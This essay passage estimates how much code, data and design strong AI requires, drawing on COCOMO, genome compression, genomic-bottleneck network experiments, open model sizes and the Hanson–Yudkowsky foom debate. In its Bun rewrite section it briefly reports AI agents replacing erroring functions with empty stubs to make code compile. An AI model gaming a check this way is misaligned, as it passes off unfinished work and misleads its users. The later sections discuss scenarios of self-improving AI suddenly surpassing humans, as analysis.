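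Carmack reasoned from the previous decade of machine learning that the important things people still didn't know were probably simple. He didn't derive his figure from any measurement. He also expected the program to need thousands of graphics chips, a lot of data and then an education, so his figure covers only the design. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's estimate of a million lines, which is based on the genome, also covers only the design. Cherniak's billion statements are mostly things that an education would supply, so he and Carmack could both be right.

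Carmack added that all the code would easily fit on a thumb drive, but almost any program would, since a million lines of 40 characters take up only 40 megabytes.

### From lines to years of work

Software engineers have formulas for turning lines of code into labour. The best known is COCOMO, which the engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981 after studying 63 finished projects. In its basic form, for an ordinary project,

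effort in person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines)^1.05

The exponent is slightly above 1 because larger programs need more coordination, so doubling the length multiplies the effort by about 2.07. For software that has to work under tight constraints, as missile-defence software would, Boehm replaced 2.4 with 3.6 and 1.05 with 1.20. In person-years, the formulas give:

| Lines of code | Ordinary project | Tightly constrained project |
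|---|---|---|
| 30,000 (in Carmack's range) | 7 | 18 |
| 1 million (Kurzweil) | 280 | 1,200 |
| 10 million (missile defence) | 3,200 | 19,000 |
| 1 billion (Cherniak) | 400,000 | 4.8 million |

The last two rows are for projects far larger than those Boehm studied. Even at a million lines, the estimate varies by a factor of four depending on which kind of project strong AI is, and nobody knows which kind it is.

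A more serious problem is that the formula, like Turing's rate of a thousand digits a day, leaves out the time needed to work out what to write. If Carmack is right about the 30,000 lines, writing them would take about seven person-years whether somebody has the missing insights tomorrow or in fifty years. Lenat and colleagues similarly wrote in 1985 that the standard methods of software engineering, which start from a detailed specification, had been of little use in AI. *Function points*, a measure that Allan Albrecht of IBM introduced in 1979, have the same weakness. They replace lines with a count of a program's inputs, outputs and files, which makes the estimate independent of the programming language, but someone first has to list what the program will do.

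Lines of code are a poor unit of complexity. In May 2026 the engineer Jarred Sumner had AI agents translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the language Zig into the language Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, gives the length as 535,496 lines without comments before the translation and about 780,000 lines afterwards, though the second figure may include comments. The two versions were meant to behave identically, and the compiled program became several megabytes smaller. Neither figure includes the large libraries that Bun relies on, such as a complete JavaScript engine and a database. Carmack's estimate also leaves out libraries. He said that a few lines of Python can now do what nobody could do ten years earlier, because they call on libraries that other people wrote. Programmers also differ in how much they put on a line.

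The same project shows how much AI agents have changed the conversion from lines of code to labour. COCOMO gives about 147 person-years for a program of 535,000 lines. Sumner guessed that three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed a year to translate it by hand. One engineer using agents did it in 11 days, with about $165,000 of computation at list prices. A translation skips most of the design work that COCOMO includes, which probably explains much of the difference between 147 person-years and three. The agents reduced the labour by a further factor of about a hundred compared with Sumner's guess.

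Up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked on Bun at once. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching for problems. When he asked the copies to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, and he had to change their instructions. The finished version passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make about a million checks, but users and developers later found 19 things that the translation had broken.

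Bun was unusually easy to translate, because the old program already determined what the new one should do, and the tests were in a different language that didn't need translating. The builders of the first strong AI have no earlier version to translate. They also face the problem Cherniak raised, that nobody can say in general which of a mind's answers are mistakes. At Bun's price per line, writing Carmack's 30,000 lines would cost about $9,000, but somebody would first have to find the missing insights.

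## The human genome as a limit on the brain's design

Kurzweil's million lines come from the size of the human genome. A fertilised egg grows into a person with a brain, and most of what it inherits is in its DNA, so the length of that DNA should limit how much design a brain needs. Kurzweil presented the calculation in August 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. Ganapati, in *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*, reported the steps:

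1. The genome is a chain of about 3 billion base pairs. Each has four possible forms, which two bits can tell apart, so the whole chain holds 6 billion bits, or 750 million bytes. Kurzweil rounded this up to 800 million.
2. The chain contains many repeats. Kurzweil thought lossless compression, which shortens a file without losing anything in it, would reduce it to 50 million bytes.
3. He gave half of that to the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes.
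4. At 25 bytes a line, this makes a million lines of code.

The neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate the brain.

The first step is just counting. Dynomight's *How Much Information is in DNA?* puts the total at about 1.5 billion bytes because people carry two copies of each chromosome, but the copies are so alike that the second adds little. The last two steps are rough. Brain cells and liver cells use many of the same genes, so there is no clean way to assign half the genome to the brain. Kurzweil also divided compressed bytes by the length of an uncompressed line. Source code often compresses to a quarter of its size, so 25 million compressed bytes could hold about 2.5 million lines of 40 characters. The error in the second step is much larger than these.

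### Compressing the genome

Kurzweil's estimate of the genome's compressed size rose from 23 million bytes in Edge's *One Half an Argument* to between 50 and 100 million in a later talk (Kurzweil, 2007). In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he gave a figure of 12 million bytes for the brain. His main example of a repeated sequence was Alu, which he said occurs 300,000 times.

Real compressors don't come close to any of these figures. *JARVIS3* (Sousa, Pinho and Pratas, 2024) reported compressing a complete human genome to about 539 million bytes, the best result on its benchmark up to then. That is roughly 30% smaller than the genome stored at two bits per base pair, and almost eleven times Kurzweil's 50 million.

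Alu can't explain the gap. It is about 300 base pairs long, so 300,000 copies take up 22.5 million bytes, or 3% of the genome. According to Dynomight, repeats of every kind make up 50 to 60% of human DNA. Even if they all compressed to nothing, the rest would take 300 million bytes or more at two bits per base pair, and compressors save little on DNA that doesn't repeat. The repeats also don't compress to nothing, because their copies have been mutating separately for millions of years and a lossless compressor has to record every difference.

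Much smaller figures exist. *Hecate* (Szewczyk and Rahmann, 2026) mentions a method that fits a person's genome into an email attachment. It lists only the differences from a reference genome that the recipient already has. These differences typically amount to about 20 million base pairs, or 0.6% of the total. The file is enough to identify a person, but it contains very little of the information needed to build one because it omits everything that matches the reference.

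It is very unlikely that a 50-million-byte program could print the human genome, because mutations are close to random and random changes don't compress. Nobody can prove that no such program exists, for the same reasons that make all proofs of this kind hard.

### Counting only the DNA that matters

A builder doesn't need every base pair, because the design doesn't depend on positions where a mutation makes no difference to the organism. Biologists estimate how much DNA matters by comparing species. Natural selection removes harmful mutations, so the positions where mutations do harm, which biologists call constrained, change more slowly than the rest.

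Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, reached their estimate by comparing pairs of mammals. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, reports a higher estimate from 240 mammals, and *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* gives a lower one from primates alone.

| Comparison | Share of genome | Base pairs | Size at 2 bits each |
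|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of mammals (Rands and colleagues) | 8.2% | 253 million | 63 million bytes |
| 240 mammals (Ponting) | at least 11.6% | 332 million | 83 million bytes |
| 239 primates | 5.1% | 157 million | 39 million bytes |

Kurzweil's 50 million lies within this range and is a reasonable figure for the part of the genome that matters, though lossless compression doesn't produce it. The estimates could be too high, because many constrained positions probably tolerate more than one base and so carry less than two bits. They could also be too low, because comparisons across many species can miss DNA that became useful only recently, and some stretches may matter for their length rather than their sequence.

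Dynomight suggests a better definition of the information in DNA: the length of the shortest DNA that would still grow into the same person. Dynomight guesses that this is between 60 and 750 million bytes, but the calculation counts the two bits per base pair twice. Counting them once, with the same assumptions, gives 30 to 375 million bytes.

### The dispute of 2010

The biologist PZ Myers, annoyed by a report of Kurzweil's talk, argued in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* that the brain's design is not in the genome at all. He wrote, "The genome is not the program; it's the data." In his account, the genome holds a set of molecular tools, and switches that make cells respond to their surroundings, and the brain develops as billions of cells affect one another. Anyone trying to work out the design from DNA would have to simulate all of development.

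One of his examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that is active in the brain. He mocked the idea that 12 bytes of code could represent it. He seems to have got the 12 bytes by applying Kurzweil's overall compression factor of 16 to a single protein. That is unfair, because Kurzweil expected the savings to come from repeats. Protein sequences hardly compress, and this one needs about 100 bytes. But his main point still holds, because biologists learned what RHEB does by experiment, not by reading its sequence. They found that it helps to control cell growth by activating one group of proteins and inhibiting another.

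Myers correctly predicted that in 2020 nobody would be able to enter an unknown protein sequence into a computer and get back a complete description of its functions. By then, DeepMind's AlphaFold could accurately predict the shapes of many proteins, but a protein's shape doesn't reveal everything it does in a living cell.

Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain from DNA. He was answering people who thought a comparable system would take trillions of lines of code, and he cited the genome as one of several reasons to think the design was simpler. He claimed that the genome limits how much information the brain contains before it interacts with its environment. He added that much of the brain's structure is repeated. The cerebellum, for instance, contains about ten billion copies of a module made of four types of neuron.

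Myers was not persuaded in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*. He argued that the size of a small seed doesn't limit the result if later events keep adding information to the process it starts. Similarly, you can't count the transistors in an Intel chip and conclude that operating systems and computer games must be small.

The chip is a good comparison for an adult brain, which is full of things its owner has learned, but a poor one for the brain's design, because software reaches a chip from outside, whereas interactions between cells arise within the brain. If a process follows fixed rules, a program containing the rules and the starting state can reproduce the outcome. The shortest description of the outcome therefore can't be much longer than a description of the rules and starting state, however intricate the outcome looks. Kurzweil's own illustration was the Mandelbrot set,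 an endlessly detailed picture that comes from a formula a few symbols long.

Chance does add information during development. Myers pointed out that every pyramidal neuron, the most common type in the cortex, has its own pattern of branches, which the genome doesn't specify. But identical twins' brains differ in such details and both work, so a builder could fill them in with a random number generator. Copying a particular person's brain would require the details of that brain.

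The neurologist Steven Novella reviewed the argument in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) and agreed more with Myers, though he thought Myers too harsh. He accepted that Kurzweil wasn't trying to derive the brain's design from the genome, and that some technologies improve exponentially. But he objected that there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, seeing in depth needs input from both eyes, and language areas need to hear language. He also argued that one can't specify the cortex by describing a module and adding "repeat a billion times", because each copy has its own connections to other regions and to the body. He thought the orderly grid of the primary visual cortex was the easiest case and a bad guide to the regions that handle abstract thought.

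Novella is right that no moment in development neatly separates the brain's design from what it learns. But a brain can need input without needing much information from it. A developing visual cortex can use almost any ordinary surroundings, and a builder could supply pictures without designing them. Some circuits develop without such input. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (Lachi, Huang and colleagues) describes an experiment in which researchers blocked all neural activity in fish during development. As soon as the activity returned, the fish could swim and respond appropriately to what they saw. This is evidence against Novella's claim as a general rule, though the result may not apply to the human cortex.

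### The cell as an interpreter

Myers was also right that a genome does nothing by itself, which Kurzweil's arithmetic leaves out. The egg cell supplies the machinery that reads it, the womb supplies warmth and chemicals, and physics folds the proteins. To run the genome on a computer, a programmer would have to write an interpreter that did all of this. The invariance theorem guarantees that such an interpreter adds only a fixed number of bits, but it does not establish how many.

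The egg itself may not add much information to what the genome contains. A list of the amounts of 20,000 proteins, at four bytes each, takes 80,000 bytes, and the genome already encodes the proteins themselves. Their positions in the cell would add more. The basic laws of physics also have a short description, but no computer could use them to simulate a growing embryo atom by atom. A simulation that took shortcuts would run faster but need a longer program, and nobody knows how much longer.

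The genome gives a fairly good upper bound on the complexity of a human learner's design if running time doesn't matter, but it isn't a proven bound for a program that runs at a useful speed. An engineer's design might still be simpler than the genome, since a thinking machine doesn't have to grow from an egg or make its own proteins.

A short design may still be very hard to find, as with Turing's child machine. Kurzweil remarked in 2007 that the compressed genome is smaller than Microsoft Word, and concluded that people can manage this level of complexity. But Word's programmers knew what the program was supposed to do, so its size doesn't show how hard it would be to find a design of similar length without that knowledge.

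### The genomic bottleneck

If the genome is so small, it can't contain a list of the brain's connections. Koulakov, in *Brain evolution as a machine learning algorithm*, estimates how long the list would be for the human cortex:

10^10 neurons × 10^4 synapses per neuron × 33 bits ≈ 3.3 × 10^15 bits ≈ 400 terabytes

Specifying a synapse's target takes about 33 bits, enough to identify one of 10^10 neurons (log₂ 10^10 ≈ 33). A list of every synapse's target would be more than 500,000 times as long as the genome. Other estimates are lower, but even 10^15 bits would be over 160,000 times the length of the genome.

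A small animal's genome can be large enough to specify every connection between its neurons. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of which neurons connect to which has 302², or about 91,000, entries. At one bit per entry, the worm's genome of about 2 × 10^8 bits could hold about two thousand copies of the table. The human genome is only about 30 times the size of the worm's.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and his colleagues call this mismatch the *genomic bottleneck*. They infer that the genome must contain rules for wiring, not a wiring diagram. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size. Other rules depend on marker molecules on cell surfaces, which growing nerve fibres use to find their targets. The arithmetic doesn't show that rules this compact can produce clever behaviour, but spiders are evidence that they can, because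 a spider that builds a web without being taught must have quite specific innate wiring.

### Squeezing a network through a small one

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), tested the idea on pairs of artificial neural networks. The larger network in each pair, the p-network (for phenotype), does a task such as recognising handwritten digits. The smaller one, the g-network (for genome), takes the short binary labels of two neurons in the p-network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running the g-network on every pair of neurons produces the whole p-network.

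To find a good g-network, they trained the p-network on the task for a while, trained the g-network to reproduce the resulting connection strengths, and started the next round from the g-network's output. After 500 rounds, they tested p-networks as the g-network produced them, without any training on the task. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs. Both have ten categories, so guessing scores 10%.

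| Task | Parameters in p-network | Compression | Score "at birth" | Score of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| MNIST | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,369,738 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

Shuffling the connection strengths in the MNIST network reduced its score at birth to chance, so the g-network had captured more than the right mix of strong and weak connections. In the video game BeamRider, networks kept nearly all their skill when compressed up to about 3,500-fold.

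Shuvaev and colleagues also suspected that a bottleneck would force networks to keep what is generally useful and drop what is specific to one task. The evidence for this is mixed. When a g-network trained on digits was used for recognising clothes, the p-network it produced learned somewhat more slowly than one that started from random connections. Transfer from CIFAR-10 photographs to pictures of house numbers went much better, and starting from the compressed network worked as well as starting from the original, with 92 times fewer parameters to pass on. When they transferred only the first layer, the compressed version did better, reaching 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data instead of 4.8. But transferring only the last two layers slowed learning. On CIFAR-10 itself, the compressed networks had a head start but then learned no faster than others.

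In tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal, ordinary training often produced networks that made it tumble along on its head or slide on its back, which earned plenty of reward. Networks that had been through a 4.9-fold bottleneck made it run normally. When gravity was increased by half, these networks did badly at first but adapted much faster than uncompressed ones, which had to unlearn those ways of moving.

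These experiments show that a short description can produce a network with specific skills and no experience, but not that the human genome does this for the cortex, which would take compression by a factor of at least 100,000. Ordinary networks also have more parameters than they need, since engineers can often delete 90% of them with little loss. The parameter counts leave out the layout of the p-network, which the researchers chose by hand. The method also feeds what a network has learned back into its "genome", which evolution can't do.

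In principle, the method could achieve much greater compression. Identifying any one of N neurons takes only log₂ N bits, so the smallest possible g-network grows very slowly as the p-network gets larger. Only experiments can show whether a g-network that small could describe a useful brain.

### Wiring by cell type

Later models are somewhat closer to biology. Lachi and colleagues sort neurons into types and let the "genome" specify only the average and variability of connection strengths between each pair of types. Each network is then drawn at random from these distributions. On MNIST and CIFAR, this method did worse than the earlier one at low compression but better at high compression. In tests with simulated walking animals, performance fell slowly as the researchers reduced the number of types, then steeply at around sixteen. Networks drawn from the same genome also suited different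 bodies, so some performed better than others when the researchers lengthened the animal's legs.

*Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) surveys related approaches. In one, a few genes determine all the connections through a table of rules for how the genes interact. For 10,000 neurons and 100 genes, the full table of connections has 100 million entries, while the rules and the list of which genes each neuron uses have about 2 million in total. In another, Stöckl, Lang and Maass used an evolutionary search to choose the connection probabilities between cell types. The resulting networks of spiking neurons, which communicate in pulses as real ones do, could control movement without training.

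Compression can also work for networks with internal memory. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) applied it to a network made of several modules and found that heavily compressed networks performed as well as directly trained ones on two tasks. All these tasks are far simpler than anything that would distinguish a human brain from a mouse's, so the results support the general idea of compact wiring rules more than any particular figure in megabytes.

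### A few kilobytes, or more than the genome

The part of the genome that an AI builder would need to match may be much smaller than 25 million bytes. Genes in the brain have to make proteins, control the concentrations of chemicals and keep cells alive, none of which a computer needs to do. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes believes that the whole neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles most reasoning and language, runs a single learning algorithm. A programmer who knew that algorithm would need only a list of which regions connect to which and some settings for each region, such as when it should stop learning. Byrnes guessed, with very low confidence, that the list and settings would come to a few kilobytes.

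The size is plausible for such a list. If there are 180 regions, a connection between two of them takes about 15 bits to write down, so 2,000 connections fit into four kilobytes. But the guess leaves out the learning algorithm, which nobody knows how to write, and the rest of the brain, including whatever makes a baby pay attention to speech. It also assumes that the cortex is as uniform as Byrnes thinks. If Novella is right that each region's detailed wiring matters and that experience doesn't produce it, a few kilobytes would be far too little.

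Comparing humans with chimpanzees also suggests a fairly small number. Dynomight puts their DNA at around 96% identical, which leaves about 120 million base pairs of difference. If 8 to 12% of those matter, the same share as in the genome as a whole, the differences that matter come to roughly 3 million bytes, which cover the body as well as the brain. The figure is crude, and it leaves out whatever people and chimpanzees have in common, which an engineer starting from nothing would also need.

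One argument for a larger number is that people inherit culture as well as DNA. Someone born 50,000 years ago had much the same genome as an engineer or a lawyer today but could not have done either job. People learn the skills for these jobs through language, schools, books and watching others. Kurzweil agreed that even a perfect simulation of the brain would do nothing useful until somebody trained it.

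A person who hears or reads 20,000 words a day for twenty years takes in 146 million words, or nearly 900 million characters. English text carries about one bit per character once a good predictor has removed the redundancy, so the total is about 110 million bytes. This is more than any of the estimates of constrained DNA in the table, and it leaves out everything the person sees and does. People forget most of the exact words, but they also benefit from earlier generations' choices about what to teach, since schools present the results of centuries of trial and error in an order that children can follow.

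Almost all of this is learned, so it doesn't raise the limit the genome sets on the brain's design. A machine built within that limit would therefore still need something like a human upbringing before it could do human work. Much of what it would have to learn already exists as text, which a builder can copy instead of writing.

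## What existing AI systems consist of

Builders of language models copy existing text instead of writing it. Some of their systems are public, so anyone can measure how much code, data and learned content these systems contain and use the results to check the estimates so far. The sizes range from kilobytes to terabytes.

*microgpt*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026), is a complete language model in 200 lines of Python. The program downloads a list of about 32,000 first names and learns to make up new ones. It goes through a name letter by letter, giving every possible next letter a probability, and then adjusts all its parameters slightly to make the letters that actually came next more probable. It has 4,192 parameters and, according to *Karpathy's MicroGPT* (weihaoqu), trains in about a minute. It uses the design of OpenAI's GPT-2 with minor changes. Karpathy calls the file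 the complete algorithm and says that everything else is just efficiency.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a 2026 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which lets anyone download the model's weights (the trained parameters). DeepSeek says the model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word). The rest belong to specialised subnetworks, called experts, that the token doesn't pass through. Lockwood reports in *DeepSeek V4 Pro* that the company trained the model on 33 trillion tokens and stores most of the weights at four bits each.

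| What one counts | microgpt | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Model and training code | 10 kB | no public figure (nanochat: 334 kB) |
| Interpreter and libraries | several MB | several GB |
| Training data | 0.2 MB | about 130 TB |
| Weights | 34 kB | 0.8 to 0.9 TB |

The data figure for DeepSeek assumes four bytes of text per token, and the amount of distinct text is smaller if the company used some of it more than once. The best public guide to the size of the code is nanochat, a larger program by Karpathy that trains a small chatbot and runs it on a web page. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, describes it as about 8,000 lines that can produce a working model for around $100, and *Build a ChatGPT Clone for $100* puts it at about 334 kB. Training on thousands of chips takes more code, but a hundred times as much would still be only 33 MB. nanochat also relies on the PyTorch library, which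 takes up several gigabytes together with the software for NVIDIA's chips.

The table leaves out the software that turns a model into an agent by carrying out the commands it writes and returning the results. A basic version is a loop of about a hundred lines. Commercial versions are much larger, but few companies publish their size.

Efficiency matters more than Karpathy's "just" suggests. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. If microgpt finishes in a minute, it therefore does roughly 3 million useful operations a second. By the same rule, DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10^25 operations to train, which would take 100 billion years at microgpt's speed.

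### What should count

An estimate of how much programmers have to write should count the code but not the weights, because training produces the weights. Raising microgpt's number of layers from 1 to 100 adds two characters to the code and multiplies the number of parameters by more than seventy. The libraries took a great deal of work, but other people have already done it.

An estimate of what a working system has to contain should also count the weights. Making the system takes data too, but adding the data to the weights would count the same content twice, since training computes the weights from the data. microgpt is small enough to show this exactly. It fixes its random numbers in advance, so it produces the same weights every time it runs on the same list of names. It trains for 1,000 steps and uses one name in each, so it doesn't train on the other 31,000. The code and those 1,000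 names come to about 17 kB, half the size of the weights they determine. The description length of microgpt's weights is therefore at most half their file size, if one takes the Python interpreter as given.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training data take up about 150 times as much space as its weights, which occupy 0.9 TB. Even if the text compressed to one bit per character, it would fill about 16 TB, so the weights can't contain a full copy of it. Because the weights are smaller than the data, their size is the better upper bound on the content needed to do what this model does. It is an upper bound for strong AI only if the model qualifies as strong AI.

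The split between code and weights also supports the suspicion that Carmack's tens of thousands of lines and Cherniak's billion statements estimated different things. nanochat has fewer lines than Carmack expected, while DeepSeek's weights take up about twenty times the space of a billion 40-character statements.

### Compressing a trained network

The true requirement may be well below 0.9 TB, because trained networks compress well. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, an open-weight model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 5.6 TB at the traditional 16 bits each. Moonshot switched to four-bit weights for the later stages of training, which brings the total to about 1.4 TB. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* then cut the experts to 2.5 bits per parameter, which shrinks the whole model to about 0.9 TB, small enough to fit on a single machine with eight chips. These savings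 come only from rounding the weights. Engineers can also delete connections, or train a small network to imitate a large one, which is called *distillation*. Tenfold reductions are common, and larger ones are possible with some loss of accuracy.

But nobody knows how to train the same small network from scratch on the original data, so developers have to train the large one first. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks distillation is the main reason the computation needed to run a language model of a given quality has been falling about threefold a year. As the largest models improve, so do the small ones that learn from them. The compressed size is therefore a fair bound on what a finished system must hold, but is not enough to estimate what its builders will need. A better training method could produce the small network directly, and nobody has shown that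 such a method is impossible.

A smaller model can also partly make up for its size by computing for longer. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash, which has less than a fifth of V4-Pro's parameters, reasons about as well as V4-Pro when given a larger thinking budget. It is slightly behind on the hardest agent tasks and on tests of pure knowledge, so much of the larger model's extra size probably stores facts.

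### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2008, long before anyone could measure today's AI systems, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about how suddenly strong AI would arrive. Much of the argument, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), depends on whether intelligence consists mostly of many accumulated pieces of content or of a few architectural ideas.

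Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that plans to improve a set of tools, use them to improve each other, and keep going in private until it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that a trip to the future to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that most tools need a few key insights and also "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

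Hanson thought the same about minds. He admired Cyc, and expected that people would have to enter knowledge by hand until a system had enough of it to read and learn for itself. On this view, AI improves gradually as many groups add and share content, and no project gets far ahead. He also listed conditions that would let one competitor get far ahead, such as "lumpy design", where quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. Information leaks would have the opposite effect, because rivals could copy the leader.

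Yudkowsky accepted the list but added *recursivity*, the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own ability to produce. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart hadn't. He expected the design of a mind to be small, and cited the 750 megabytes of the human genome, most of which he considered junk. If a few ideas are enough, a small group might find the last one and go from an unimpressive system to an overwhelming one within weeks or months, as the system improved itself. He thought real AI was more likely to come from such a group than from a large industry.

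The measured sizes are strong evidence against Hanson's expectation about hand-entered knowledge. Nobody entered DeepSeek's 0.9 TB by hand, and a program the size of nanochat is enough to produce a model that can hold a conversation. Hanson was right that a capable system needs an enormous amount of content, but the system can extract it from text that millions of people wrote for other reasons.

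The record on suddenness is so far closer to Hanson's view. A large industry has developed language models over many years, through many partly useful versions, and competitors have stayed close to each other. DeepSeek released its weights under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, which is about as complete as a leak can be. But Yudkowsky's prediction was about the step to strong AI and beyond, and file sizes can't show how that step will go.

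### A few ideas or thousands

A short program could still be the product of thousands of small insights, if each one changed only a line or two. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) looked for such insights. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without important innovations from that period, and found that together these made training less than ten times more efficient.

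MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the same work, attributes most of the remaining gain to two innovations that help more as training runs get bigger. One was the transformer, which replaced an older type of network, the LSTM, in 2017 and 2018. The other, from 2022, was a better rule for dividing a given amount of computation between a larger model and more data.

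Byrnes explains how such innovations can make progress look more continuous than it was. Suppose the transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018 model sizes and 10N times as efficient at 2025 model sizes. If everybody switches to it in 2018 and then only builds bigger models, researchers using the usual method will measure another tenfold improvement in algorithms by 2025, although nobody has changed the algorithm.

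He estimates that the true improvement in the core learning algorithm since the transformer is at most about tenfold. Splitting the network into experts contributed a factor of two or three. Five other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested contributed a combined factor of less than 1.5, and he allows another factor of two for techniques they didn't test. He wrote this quickly and says he is not an expert on training language models.

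If these figures are right, the design was lumpier than Hanson expected, at least when measured by how much computation a model needs to learn to predict text. That measure doesn't capture the benefits of methods that let a model handle long documents, follow instructions or reason at length before answering, and some of those methods may have needed many small insights. The consequences for Yudkowsky's self-improving system are also unclear. An AI limited to a fixed amount of hardware would gain less from ideas that help only at larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that such ideas could support an argument for or against a software-driven explosion, depending on one's other assumptions.

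### What a short program hides

Correcting the rule for dividing computation between model size and data took almost no code, but finding the mistake took a series of very large training runs, which is partly why it went unnoticed for years. Even microgpt contains more than half a dozen numbers, each only a few characters long, that look arbitrary and that people settle on by trial and error, such as a learning rate of 0.01. Karpathy describes the whole file as the outcome of several earlier projects and "a decade-long obsession" with simplifying language models. Its 10 kB include neither that earlier work nor the failed designs that other researchers abandoned.

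The work that goes into data is even easier to miss. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computation to train GPT-2 in 2019. By early 2026, nanochat could match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (code better fitted to the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

He chose the factors to fit the total, so they are only a plausible story. But the data did change a lot. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat learns from educational pages that people selected much more carefully. This more careful selection adds no lines to nanochat's code. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer, because it includes gains from better data.

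AI companies also pay experts to write new training material and, according to Byrnes, spend billions of dollars a year on it. This is the closest current practice to what Hanson had in mind. As with Cyc, people write out what a machine should know, but as worked examples instead of logical rules. Outsiders can't easily judge how much of a leading model's ability comes from this material. NVIDIA's page for Kimi K3, for example, lists "Undisclosed" for the size of the training data and for how Moonshot collected and labelled them.

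So the length of the measured code is a good upper bound on the length of a language model's design, if the libraries and the data are taken as given. A newcomer with only the code would still have to assemble the data.

### Byrnes's simpler design

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom and Doom 1*, argues that a much better design than the language model remains to be found, and that it will be simpler and cheaper. He doesn't think language models will ever reach AGI, though he uses the term for something more demanding than most people do, such as a system that can found a company and bring it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without human help. He thinks language models lack the "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that engineers make up for this with huge amounts of computation and labour.

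His evidence that the core exists is the learning algorithm he attributes to the human cortex. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and its design is small enough to fit into the genome. People also invented farming, science and rockets without any change to the design of their brains, which evolution had shaped for other purposes.

From this he infers that a human-level system should need only about one gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a home computer, even for training. Tens of thousands of groups could then build one. He also guesses that it will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the first version that does anything impressive to superintelligence, meaning a system far better than people at essentially everything. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario that assumes continued progress with language models, puts the figure at millions of person-years.

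An obvious objection is that somebody would already have found such a profitable design. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but points to wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin, which people could have invented years earlier. He adds that many mathematical proofs are short and elegant but took a very long time to find.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, accepts that the core might be simple but denies that this would make it arrive suddenly. He points out that language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, yet getting from there to current systems took years of research. He expects people to build inefficient versions of any new design first, run them in large data centres and combine them with language models. He thinks somebody would be automating large parts of AI research with a much bigger machine more than a year before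 anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

Byrnes compared the new design to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself, because AlphaZero far surpassed skilled humans soon after matching them. Greenblatt estimates that going from matching skilled humans to far surpassing them takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. He also notes that computers took many years to progress through the range of human skill in both games.

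Another reader drew a similar conclusion from evolution, arguing that it can keep a change only if the change is useful straight away. The brain's algorithm must then consist of many parts that each helped when they appeared, the reader reasoned, so engineers who have found half of them should already have something that works. Byrnes answered that a half-finished version may well work, but that nobody will be impressed until it does things language models can't, and by then it will be nearly complete. Someone else compared the problem to copying a steam engine. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all ran, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece may see nothing move until the last piece is in place.

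Greenblatt's objection is the strongest of these, because it needs no theory of the brain. Byrnes's answer relies on language models setting a high bar for what counts as impressive, but a new design could also prove itself by improving language models. He doubts that combining the two would help much, arguing that language models learn by imitation and the cortex doesn't. He may be right, but nobody has built such a design yet. One of his related predictions already looks wrong. He expected language models to remain research aids comparable to search engines and programming tools, but in November 2026, as Maier reported, OpenAI released the AI-generated proof that settled the exponent of matrix multiplication.

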